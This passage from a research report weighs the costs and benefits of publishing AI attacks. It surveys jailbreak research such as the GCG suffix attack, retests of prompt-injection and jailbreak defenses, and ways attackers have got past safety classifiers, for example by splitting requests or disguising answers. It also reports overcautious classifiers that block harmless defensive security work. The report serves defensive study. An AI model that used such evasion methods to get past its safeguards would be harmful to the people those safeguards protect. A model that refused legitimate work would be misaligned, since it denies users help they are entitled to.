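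Private reporting is still the better choice, but rediscovery rates limit how long a vendor can safely wait to act on a report. At 15 to 20 percent a year, a vendor that waits a year to act on a hundred flaws should expect other people to have found 15 to 20 of them.

### Exploit code and ready-made tools

A description of a flaw is much less useful to most attackers than a program that exploits it. Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found relatively few intrusions when only a description was available and far more once tools appeared. Attackers can start using published exploit code quickly. According to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*, honeypots detected attacks on one flaw in a network security product within six days of the release of sample exploit code.

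It is harder to say how much the exploit code itself raises the chance of an attack. People tend to write exploit code for flaws that affect popular programs and give an intruder a lot of control, and those flaws would interest attackers even without the code. The honeypot study by Arora and colleagues found no significant effect of exploit code, but it could hardly have detected one, because its regression already had a separate term for almost every flaw that attackers had tried. That left little variation in attacks for exploit code to explain.

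Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, searched malware for code from offensive security tools, which are programs that security professionals write to imitate attackers and then release for anyone to use. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) describes how he generated the many code patterns that dozens of these tools can produce when compiled, then looked for those patterns in Intezer's malware database. He found borrowed code that earlier reports had missed because attackers often build a published component into a larger program of their own.

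The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) counts 80 projects that Intezer checked in this way and another 29 script-based tools that it added from existing reports. The news site ZDNet gave the total as 129 in its October 2020 coverage of the study. Attackers most often borrowed remote access tools, which let an intruder control a computer from a distance, and code that hides one program inside another's memory. Litvak said that remote access tools and similar frameworks contain everything an attacker needs for the next intrusion, and he doubted that releasing them was beneficial.

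ZDNet also reported that attackers seldom used the published programs for stealing passwords, because criminal forums already offered better ones. It said they rarely adopted tools that took a deeper understanding to use, even when the tools were clearly powerful. Litvak suggested that people who release attack tools could deliberately make them more complex to deter attackers.

Those two exceptions fit the theory well. Publishing the password stealer gave criminals little they couldn't already get, and the other tool was too difficult for many of the moderately skilled people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone." The tools that did spread saved ordinary attackers effort.

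Skilled attackers also used published tools, but for different reasons. The Daily Swig describes three levels of user. The least skilled groups pasted in code they hardly understood, and often forgot to remove text that revealed its source. Most cybercriminals understood the tools well enough to adapt them. The most sophisticated groups, many of them working for states, combined published tools with their own. A group known as Turla had used Metasploit, a widely available attack framework, for two years to gain initial access to networks. If an attempt failed, investigators found only traces of a program that anybody could have used.

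### The dispute over releasing attack tools

Critics say these releases give attackers free software that would otherwise take time and money to build. Litvak describes this as a lost opportunity to impose development costs on attackers. The argument applies even to attackers who could write the tools themselves. Turla could presumably have built its own, but a criminal group with a small budget saves more by borrowing, and it can use the savings to attack more victims.

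The people who release the tools reply that defenders need them. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) summarizes their argument that the tools teach new researchers, help defenders deal with newly discovered techniques and let them test their own defenses. Testers whom companies hire to break into their networks also need up-to-date tools. A shared tool may also be easier to detect than a private one. Litvak showed how to write detection rules for the code that attackers borrow, which is harder to disguise than the text around it. In June 2020, Intezer searched for one published component and found many Lazarus group tools that almost no security product had detected.

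Litvak's map supports the critics by showing that attackers of every level use the tools, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had released them. There is also no equivalent map of the benefits, such as how many break-ins testers prevented by using the same tools. Litvak told The Daily Swig that he still lacked hard data on the benefits and found the question difficult.

His findings do suggest treating some releases differently from others. Most of the defensive benefits he lists come from knowing the technique and being able to test for it. A defender can get some of these benefits from a description, a detection rule or a limited test program, without a finished remote access tool. Professional testers do need finished tools, but they could get them from a vendor that vets its customers.

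### When finding outruns fixing

These studies all date from when skilled people had to find flaws largely by hand. The French technology site Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

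Even at that steady share, attackers exploit more flaws as the total grows. At 1.4 percent, they would use about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, and twice as many if the total doubled. They may also start using some of the newest flaws later. But nearly 99 percent of the flaws had apparently led to no attacks, so a defender who could predict which ones mattered would have a manageable job.

Repairs are not keeping up in at least one large program. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a critical review in which VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent of the total were therefore marked as fixed. Some of the others may be recent reports, or may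 have been fixed without anyone updating the ledger, but such cases probably don't account for a backlog this large.

A backlog weakens one of the main arguments for publishing flaws, which is that vendors then patch them sooner. In the study by Arora and colleagues, disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days, probably in part because vendors gave the published flaws priority. This is a gain when developers have time to spare, but when they are already working at full capacity, fixing one flaw sooner delays another. Publishing a thousand flaws at once gives none of them priority, while attackers get descriptions of them all. Similarly, a rule that a finder publishes after 90 days works if most vendors can fix the flaw in that time, but if the backlog is long enough, many flaws will be published before they are patched.

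Secrecy also becomes less effective. If defenders can find thousands of flaws with AI, so can attackers who have similar models, and two people running similar models on the same code may be more likely to find the same flaws than two people working by hand. A passage quoted on Hacker News, apparently from OpenAI, says that the company's security tool independently identified code patterns matching four of six flaws that developers later fixed in dnsmasq, a networking program. This is weak evidence because it covers only one program, but four out of six is far above the yearly rediscovery rates from 2017. If rediscovery becomes that common, others may soon find a flaw that is still in a private queue.

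The two effects work against each other, and the balance depends on whether someone can fix the flaw. When a flaw is more likely to be rediscovered, it is more urgent to tell the person who can fix it, but publishing it to everyone still does little good if that person has no time. Finders can help most by supplying a tested patch or helping to decide which reports to handle first. In 2004, Rescorla argued for moving effort from finding flaws to fixing them, but his evidence about the supply of flaws was weak. His argument is stronger now because repair is clearly the bottleneck.

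If a flaw in a program will go unfixed for months, the program's users may still need a warning. A company that knows a program is unsafe can disconnect it or restrict who can reach it, often without knowing exactly how the attack works. Arora and colleagues' honeypots could not have measured this benefit because nobody was using them for real work.

### From software to AI models

Much of the recorded damage from software flaws happens because owners leave their computers unpatched for months after a fix is available. Hosted AI models, unlike downloaded ones, avoid this delay. Once the developer of a hosted model has a working fix, publishing the details of an attack should therefore do less harm than publishing a patched software flaw.

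The OpenBSD result is harder to apply to AI models. Reports there declined because developers removed flaws one at a time from code that otherwise mostly stayed the same. Retraining a model changes more than the flaw being fixed, and the next model may have new jailbreaks. People could therefore keep finding jailbreaks at a steady rate for years, even if developers responded to every report. Rescorla thought routine publication was not worthwhile under those conditions.

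His exception for new classes of flaw matters just as much. The first researchers to demonstrate prompt injection warned developers about a kind of weakness that affected many products. Publishing another wording of the same attack tells developers much less, though it may still help them test a defense.

The rediscovery rates describe flaws that usually took technical skill to find, so they are probably too low for jailbreaks in ordinary language.

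Litvak's findings probably apply best to AI systems, since they reflect the habits of attackers more than the details of Windows malware. They give a researcher with a new jailbreak more reason to withhold the program that automates it.

Testing these guesses would require something like the honeypot study. In 2002, anyone could set up computers on the internet and count the attacks that arrived. But attempts to jailbreak a hosted model appear in its developer's logs, so outside researchers have to ask the developer whether attempts increased after a paper was published.

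## How many attack papers are there for each defense paper, and who builds on them?

Papers about jailbreaks are public, unlike developers' logs of jailbreak attempts, so researchers can count the papers and trace who uses them. In a count from May 2026, Zhang found 1.24 attack papers in AI security for every defense paper. That ratio depends heavily on which papers Zhang looked at.

### Zhang's count

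Zhang started from 16 systematization papers, which review and organize the research in a fairly mature area of security, and sorted the works in their bibliographies into attack and defense papers. A paper that mainly evaluated an existing attack also counted as an attack paper. Zhang usually labeled a paper from its title and the systematization paper's description of it, and read the abstract if the label was still unclear. Zhang labeled papers that contained both an attack and a defense by their larger contribution, and excluded those with no dominant contribution, along with surveys, datasets and benchmarks. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers.

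The ratio varied enormously from one bibliography to another:

| Topic of the systematization paper | Attack papers | Defense papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that need no access to the model's parameters | 172 | 5 | 34.4 |
| Inferring private training data | 45 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Telling whether a text was in a language model's training data | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Copying a model by taking physical measurements of its hardware | 70 | 16 | 4.4 |
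| Evading facial recognition | 48 | 13 | 3.7 |
| Filters against jailbreaks | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
| Defenses with mathematical guarantees | 19 | 162 | 0.1 |
| Privacy guarantees for one family of simple models | 0 | 31 | 0.0 |

Attack papers outnumber defense papers in 12 of the 16 bibliographies, according to Zhang's appendix (the main text gives 11). The highest and lowest ratios mostly reflect the reviews' topics, since a review of one type of attack naturally cites attacks. Those reviews also strongly affect the total. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 bibliographies contained 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 to 1. That ratio would fall to 1.10 without the review in the table's first row and rise to 1.92 without the review of mathematical guarantees. Attack papers would still outnumber defense papers in both cases, but a different set of 16 reviews could easily have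 given a ratio far from 1.24.

An "attack paper" in this count doesn't always help people do harm. In the facial recognition row, Zhang counts ways to evade recognition as attacks because they defeat a system, but people can use them to protect themselves from being tracked in the street.

Security conferences and journals published more attack papers per defense paper than AI ones did. Security venues had 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, or 2.10 to 1, while AI venues had 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1. All four leading security conferences had more attack papers than defense papers, with ratios from 1.95 to 3.50. Four of the main AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, had slightly more defense papers, but the three main computer vision conferences had many more attack papers, with ratios of 4.64, 10 and 17. Zhang suspects that security reviewers reward attacks more. Another possible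 reason is that many defenses are new training methods, which researchers would naturally submit to machine learning conferences.

Attack and defense papers were similarly few until about 2015. Attack papers then outnumbered defense papers, and the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, peaking in 2021. Zhang takes this as evidence against the view that attacks dominate only while researchers are still mapping a new field. But new kinds of systems kept arriving, each with weaknesses nobody had mapped, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the field had stayed the same.

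Zhang also counted the attack and defense papers in another set of surveys, on subjects such as deepfakes, model theft and jailbreaks. The mean ratio of attacks to defenses, listed for 15 of these surveys, was 2.15. This overstates the imbalance, because averaging ratios exaggerates whichever side is in the numerator. If one survey cites four attacks for each defense and another cites four defenses for each attack, the two are balanced overall, but their mean ratio is 2.13. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defenses, or 1.68 to 1. The appendix also lists a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers but no ratio. Including it lowers the figure to 1.45 to 1.

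### What the count misses

Surveys of the same field can have very different ratios of attack papers to defense papers, because survey authors choose what to cite. Zhang's set includes two surveys from 2026 that both cover jailbreak attacks and defenses. One cites 25 attack papers and 31 defense papers, and the other cites 41 attack papers and 8 defense papers.

Companies also publish little about their own defenses. One of the 16 systematization papers reviewed ways to extract models from phones and other devices, and its authors knew of no industry defense against several of them. Zhang notes that such defenses may still exist, since a company has little reason to describe how it protects its models. Leaving out unpublished defenses pushes the ratio toward attacks by an unknown amount. The count also misses attacks by criminals, who don't publish their work either.

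The count is least reliable for recent years, which include almost all the research on jailbreaking chatbots. A systematization paper takes time to write and review, so it cites few of the newest papers. Zhang therefore thinks the apparent narrowing of the gap after 2022 comes from the sample. Many papers have appeared since then. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) covers 932 papers on the security of language models, including 3 from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026.

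A separate count does not depend on surveys. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The study is mainly about how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black communities, but its categories also allow a comparison of attack and defense papers. Silva found 2,182 papers on AI safety, defined narrowly as work on highly capable systems. Of these, 422 were mainly about red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it), 127 were about robustness to attacks, and 124 were about safeguards. If the last two groups count as defense, there were 1.68 red-teaming papers for each defense paper. Another 398 papers were about training models to behave as intended, which includes training them to refuse harmful requests. If those also count as defense, the ratio falls to 0.65. Silva also found that about 21 percent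 of the safety papers designed attacks. The study left out security conferences, where attack papers are more common.

Even a perfect count of papers would not show which side gains more from them. If ten papers described different wordings of the same jailbreak and one described a change in training that stopped them all, defenders would be ahead despite having fewer papers. Attackers would be ahead if a single paper broke ten published defenses. An attack paper can also give a developer the information needed to fix a system, in which case counting it on the attackers' side is misleading.

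### The afterlife of one attack

Researchers seem to return to the same attack papers more than to the same defense papers. In Zhang's figures, removing duplicates cut the number of attack papers by 18 percent and the number of defense papers by 8 percent, although some of the difference may be because several of the reviews covered overlapping attacks.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of text, called an adversarial suffix, that will jailbreak a model. Suffixes found on some models also worked on others, including ChatGPT and Claude. Members of the team founded the security company Gray Swan, whose website has a later account titled *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. According to that account, chatbots used types of neural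 network that researchers already knew were vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and the question was whether the chatbots had inherited the weakness.

Iyer and colleagues provide the best available measure of GCG's influence. They had a language model list the attacks mentioned in each of the 932 papers they studied, then merged the different names for the same attack. GCG appeared in 376 papers, or 40 percent, more than any other attack. It went by 29 names, so a simple keyword search would have missed some of these papers.

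The 376 papers are only some of those that mention GCG. They come from a database run by Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI applications. The database concentrates on attacks and vulnerabilities, but when the team checked it against the references in an independent survey, it contained only 8 of 26 relevant attack papers. It also leaves out most defense papers, so it can't show how many defense papers were written in response to GCG.

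Citation counts don't show who builds on attack papers. One catalog of AI security resources lists 890 citations for Zou and colleagues' paper, while the website Awesome LLM Papers lists 112. These counts are too far apart to rely on either as a total, and neither site sorts the citing papers into those that attack, defend or measure.

Individual papers show the range of uses. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* builds on GCG to make a stronger attack, and reports that a suffix found using one model and one request already tends to work on other models and requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) investigates why suffixes carry over between models, which matters to any developer who wants to know whether an attack on someone else's open-weight model threatens their own. Other researchers have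 built defenses specifically against GCG.

Most research on automated attacks now seems to refine or reuse existing methods. The papers that Iyer and colleagues studied mentioned 492 distinct methods for generating attacks a total of 2,465 times, or about five times each on average. They mentioned individual jailbreaks about twice each. The team classed 11 percent of the mentions of generation methods as new, compared with 22 percent for jailbreaks.

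### Old attacks as standard tests

Researchers also put published attacks into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing systems. Zhang's ratio leaves benchmarks out because they went into the third group.

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that other researchers then used as a benchmark. GCG also became one of the 18 attack methods in HarmBench, which tests whether a model will produce any of 510 kinds of harmful behavior. A developer can use such a benchmark to compare two versions of a model without inventing attacks.

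Another benchmark, JailbreakBench, stores the results of attacks so that researchers don't have to run them again. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,803 model responses in JailbreakBench's archive, produced by five attacks (including GCG) on four models. The archive marks 940 of them as successful jailbreaks, and they include defamatory articles and phishing instructions. The repository has no warning or access control, so anyone can download them.

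*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends this openness on the grounds that the code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, so malicious users could already produce the prompts. It adds that developers can train models on known jailbreaks to make them more resistant, and that the JailbreakBench team shared its material with leading AI companies before publishing it. The first reason is weaker for people who couldn't have run the code themselves, because the archive gives them finished prompts and answers. Even so, phishing instructions are easy to find elsewhere, so the archive probably helps them only a little. Chu and colleagues recommend adding ethical warnings, which may remind students to be careful but won't stop criminals. Only 6 percent of the 31 benchmarks they studied had such warnings.

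Defenders can get much of the same benefit while keeping the attacks private. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used only existing attacks, 12 in all, from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, with and without the attacks. They reported results for 11 of the attacks, which on average raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent. The team doesn't disclose which attacks it used, but lets authorized auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence. Secrecy also keeps the test useful, because developers who know the exact attacks can train a model to pass without making it safer in general.

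That problem affects every public benchmark built on old attacks, including those that use GCG. Iyer and colleagues divided attacks on language models into 24 types by target and technique, and found that the three main benchmarks covered at most six. None tested attacks meant to slow a system down or run up its costs, although one published attack made a model produce 46 times as much text as normal. The benchmarks also miss some ordinary jailbreaks. On the same AdvBench requests, a published attack of a type no benchmark covered succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for GCG. A developer who tests only against GCG could therefore conclude that a model is much safer than it is.

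Code quality limits the benefit too. Only 39 percent of the benchmarks Chu and colleagues studied had code that ran without changes. Two evaluators repaired the same programs in different ways, so teams that report results on the same benchmark may not have run the same test.

Red-teaming tools make attacks even easier to reuse by packaging them as software. In August 2024 the GCG team announced nanoGCG, which it described as a fast and easy-to-use version of its attack, according to the *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A small company can use nanoGCG to test a model before release without employing a specialist in adversarial attacks, but its convenience also helps moderately skilled attackers.

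### Why citations don't show criminal use

A citation count measures how often published papers mention a work. A fraudster who uses GCG doesn't publish a paper citing it, so the count doesn't show how many criminals use an attack.

Citations are also only a rough guide to how much researchers use a paper. Among the 31 benchmarks that Chu and colleagues studied, citations per day correlated strongly (0.71) with how widely cited the most prominent author already was. Famous authors may do better work or attract more attention, and the study couldn't separate the two. Papers with code that ran had more citations than papers without available code, but the quality of the code made no detectable difference.

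Code repositories record activity by people who never publish. By April 2025, the GCG code on GitHub had 3,836 stars and 519 forks, or copies, according to Ecosyste.ms. A star is little more than a bookmark. A fork takes one click, and some owners do nothing further with theirs. Ecosyste.ms lists one with no stars, forks or open issues. Questions from users are better evidence that people tried to run the program. In Ecosyste.ms' *llm-attacks/llm-attacks issues and pull requests*, one user asked about attacking newer models and another complained that the code didn't run. Either user could be a student, a company's tester or a criminal.

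Download counts have the same problem, and automated systems inflate them by fetching the same package every time they rebuild a program. The counts also miss people who copy the text of an attack from a web page. Chu and colleagues point out that nobody can track how many people have viewed or copied the harmful responses in JailbreakBench.

Forum posts are better evidence of purpose, since people on a criminal forum are less likely to be doing academic research. But someone who mentions an attack may never have used it, and skilled criminals may discuss their methods only in private. Relevant posts are also hard to search for. If researchers use 29 names for GCG, criminals may well use others, or share the text without naming it. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that criminals aren't interested.

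A jailbreak usually leaves no recognizable pattern in what it produces, unlike the borrowed code that Litvak traced in malware. A phishing email from a jailbroken model doesn't contain the suffix that made the model write it, and may look the same as one from a model that never refused. But the suffix does appear in the request, so the developer of a hosted model could search its logs for the exact strings printed in a paper and see when they first appeared. This would catch people who copied the strings, but not those who used the paper's code to generate new ones.

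## Have attack papers led to defenses that lasted?

Following particular attacks over time is more useful than counting citations and downloads, which can't show whether attack papers made AI systems safer. For each attack, the questions are what defenders built in response, how long it took them, whether the defense withstood attackers who knew how it worked, and whether anyone used it outside a laboratory.

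### Image classifiers

Image classifiers have the longest history of published attacks and defenses. When Szegedy and colleagues first posted their paper on adversarial examples in December 2013, they suggested adding such examples to the training data. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy found a way to make an adversarial example in a single step, which made this training fast enough to be practical. Classifiers trained this way resisted the one-step attack, but attacks that took several smaller steps still fooled them.

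In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues published the version that lasted, usually called adversarial training. They wrote the defender's task as one formula:

minimize over *θ* the average of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* is its correct label and *θ* stands for the classifier's parameters. The change *δ* must come from *S*, the set of changes the attacker may make, such as moving each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. *L* measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. In the part in brackets, the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the answer most wrong. The defender then has to choose parameters that keep that error small on average, which is the outer part.

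Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network. Madry's team approximated it by changing each picture in several small steps, each in the direction that raised the error most, and then trained the classifier on the result. They repeated this throughout training, so the attacks always targeted the classifier's current weaknesses. With seven steps per picture, training takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual.

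On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, their classifier got 87 percent of ordinary photographs right and 46 percent of attacked ones. An undefended classifier does better on ordinary photographs but scores close to zero under the same attack.

Most rival defenses from those years failed quickly. In early 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading AI conference had just accepted. Seven depended on hiding the gradient, the information an attacker uses to work out which changes to a picture will increase the error. An attacker who estimated the gradient another way could still find the errors. The team broke six of the seven completely and the other partly before the conference took place. Madry's method was one of the two that didn't depend on hiding the gradient.

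After that, researchers knew they should test defenses with adaptive attacks, but many did it badly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Madry tested 13 recent defenses and broke all of them. Most of these defenses had come with some kind of adaptive test, but the defenders had often attacked the wrong part of their own system.

Adversarial training has improved slowly since. In 2020, Francesco Croce and colleagues started RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same strong set of automated attacks on every entry. In 2024, a decade after Szegedy's paper, the best entries correctly classified 74 to 75 percent of the attacked pictures in CIFAR-10, a simple test. That was a gain of about four points a year since Madry's paper. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who built one of those entries, estimated that people would get about 90 percent right.

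Other researchers looked for guarantees, which the field calls certified robustness. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a simple one for a method called randomized smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label comes up with probability *p*, no alteration shorter than *R* can change the answer, where

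*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values, which range from 0 to 1. If *σ* is 0.25 and one label wins 98 percent of the time, *R* is about 0.51.

On ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, the team could guarantee a correct answer for 49 percent of pictures against any alteration shorter than 0.5. No later attack within that limit can undo the result, but the limit is tiny. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, moves each color value by about a third of one step out of 255.

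There is little public evidence that either method has spread far beyond research. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. It also defends only against the faint changes in *S*, but an attacker can make more obvious ones, such as putting a sticker on a road sign.

### Twelve language-model defenses, retested

Chatbot developers at first relied mainly on refusal training, guided by people's ratings of a model's answers. By 2023, GCG and many handwritten jailbreaks had shown that attackers could easily get around this training. Researchers proposed many extra defenses but tested most of them against fixed collections of old attacks or against automated attacks not adapted to the defense, repeating the mistake that Athalye's team had exposed.

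Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 of these defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned existing kinds of automated search to each defense and gave the searches plenty of computing power. It also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defenses by hand. For most of the 12 defenses, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

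| Kind of defense | Name | Attack success rate in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker shouldn't know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
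| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on a fixed benchmark. The retest used the same benchmark but searched for attacks that would beat the defense. MELON's result illustrates Kerckhoffs's rule. Its designers relied partly on a secret prompt, but the search found attacks that worked three times out of four without knowledge of that prompt.

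These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defenses on different tasks. The percentages also don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The team wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, so it set no tight limit on computing and let attackers see the confidence scores of the filters they were attacking. The team still thinks filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

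The retest also explains why false claims of safety last longer for language models than for image classifiers. Programs that are cheap to run find attacks on image classifiers better than any person can, so a leaderboard can run one on every new defense. People are still better at attacking language models. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human competitors succeeded every time, though a success by any one of them counted. A proper test of a language-model defense therefore needs skilled people trying hard to break it, and few researchers can afford that for their own work.

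### Classifiers around the model

The defense with the best record so far is a more elaborate kind of filter called Constitutional Classifiers, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2025. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They used these examples to train one classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers. They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a subject such as chemical or biological weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version, nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

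That version refused too many harmless requests. The team made a more usable one and invited the public to attack it in February 2025. Within about a week, four people got past all eight test questions, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Further attacks by Anthropic and its testers led to a redesign a year later. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers had beaten the 2025 design. Some broke a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent separately. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the answer would miss the harmful content. Both methods made the model less useful to the attacker. In a test of two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. But the difference between those scores suggests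 that someone could find an attack that lowers the model's performance less.

The repair replaced the request filter with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers then found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. That is about half as many per attempt, but with only two cases, chance could easily explain the difference. Two equally good filters would produce a gap at least this favorable about one time in four. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is more encouraging. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four they found for the older system. They found one for the new system, and it took 100 hours.

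The new filter took 50 percent more computing power to run than the old ones. To reduce this, the team had a small model screen everything and pass about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. Later it replaced the small model with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the internal activity the main model already produces while writing its answer. The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power that the new filter needed alone. It flags one in 2,000 ordinary exchanges, while the 2025 system refused about one in 260. In 1,700 hours, no tester found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

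This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but the results for an intermediate version are a reason for caution. Nobody in the reward program found a jailbreak that got that version to answer every question in full detail either. Experts outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, a month after the paper on the final system, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks of what it called the best-defended systems.

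### How hard current safeguards are to break

AISI has broken every system it has tested, so it measures how long each one takes to break. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, one expert used a publicly known weakness to get a leading model to answer requests about biological misuse in 10 minutes. Doing the same with another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. In this case, at least, defenders had blocked the attacks that were available from public sources.

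The improvement is narrow. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that breaking a model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. More capable models aren't automatically safer. In a public attack competition, a standard measure of capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

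The figures for 2026 don't show another large jump. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six hours for hacking isn't directly comparable with the seven for biology, where safeguards have been strongest. If the 10-minute figure for other subjects applied to hacking in 2025, protection against hacking requests has improved a lot.

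In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI also estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on automated attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost above $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many jailbreaks.

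FAR.AI built its attacks from known components, some of which anyone could find in 15 minutes on public forums and code sites. It says that each weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that another developer already defends against. The attacks on Grok and Gemini therefore worked because their developers hadn't adopted existing defenses, and publishing more attacks of the same kinds would do little to help. Maple and colleagues found a similar gap among open-weight models. Known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points in the three smaller models they tested, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without them. The team isn't sure why, but those models may be more robust or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

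Recent models also resist fixed attacks much better than adaptive ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost never worked on either model. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies.

OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests generally were written by attacker models to beat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models do worse. The outside tests are more informative. Four private companies attacked Astra and its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ones,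 but it had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' rules, which customers can't see. OpenAI added protections against them, but expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type.

Stronger safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. In a test by the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra refused 83 percent of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95 percent of harmless requests, compared with 99 percent for Sol. Anthropic set Fable 5's hacking classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Security workers joked on launch day that the model wouldn't do basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

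People don't always agree on whether a safeguard has failed. Before launch, 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. Within days of its release in June 2026, researchers at Amazon and elsewhere said they had jailbroken it. The US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic temporarily switched it off for everyone. But the security expert Katie Moussouris, who read one of the reports, said the researchers had got Fable 5 to review code with known flaws and write scripts to test the patches. She considered this ordinary defensive work that the safeguards had no reason to stop. Attack success rates also depend on what the tester counts as harm.

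### Prompt injection

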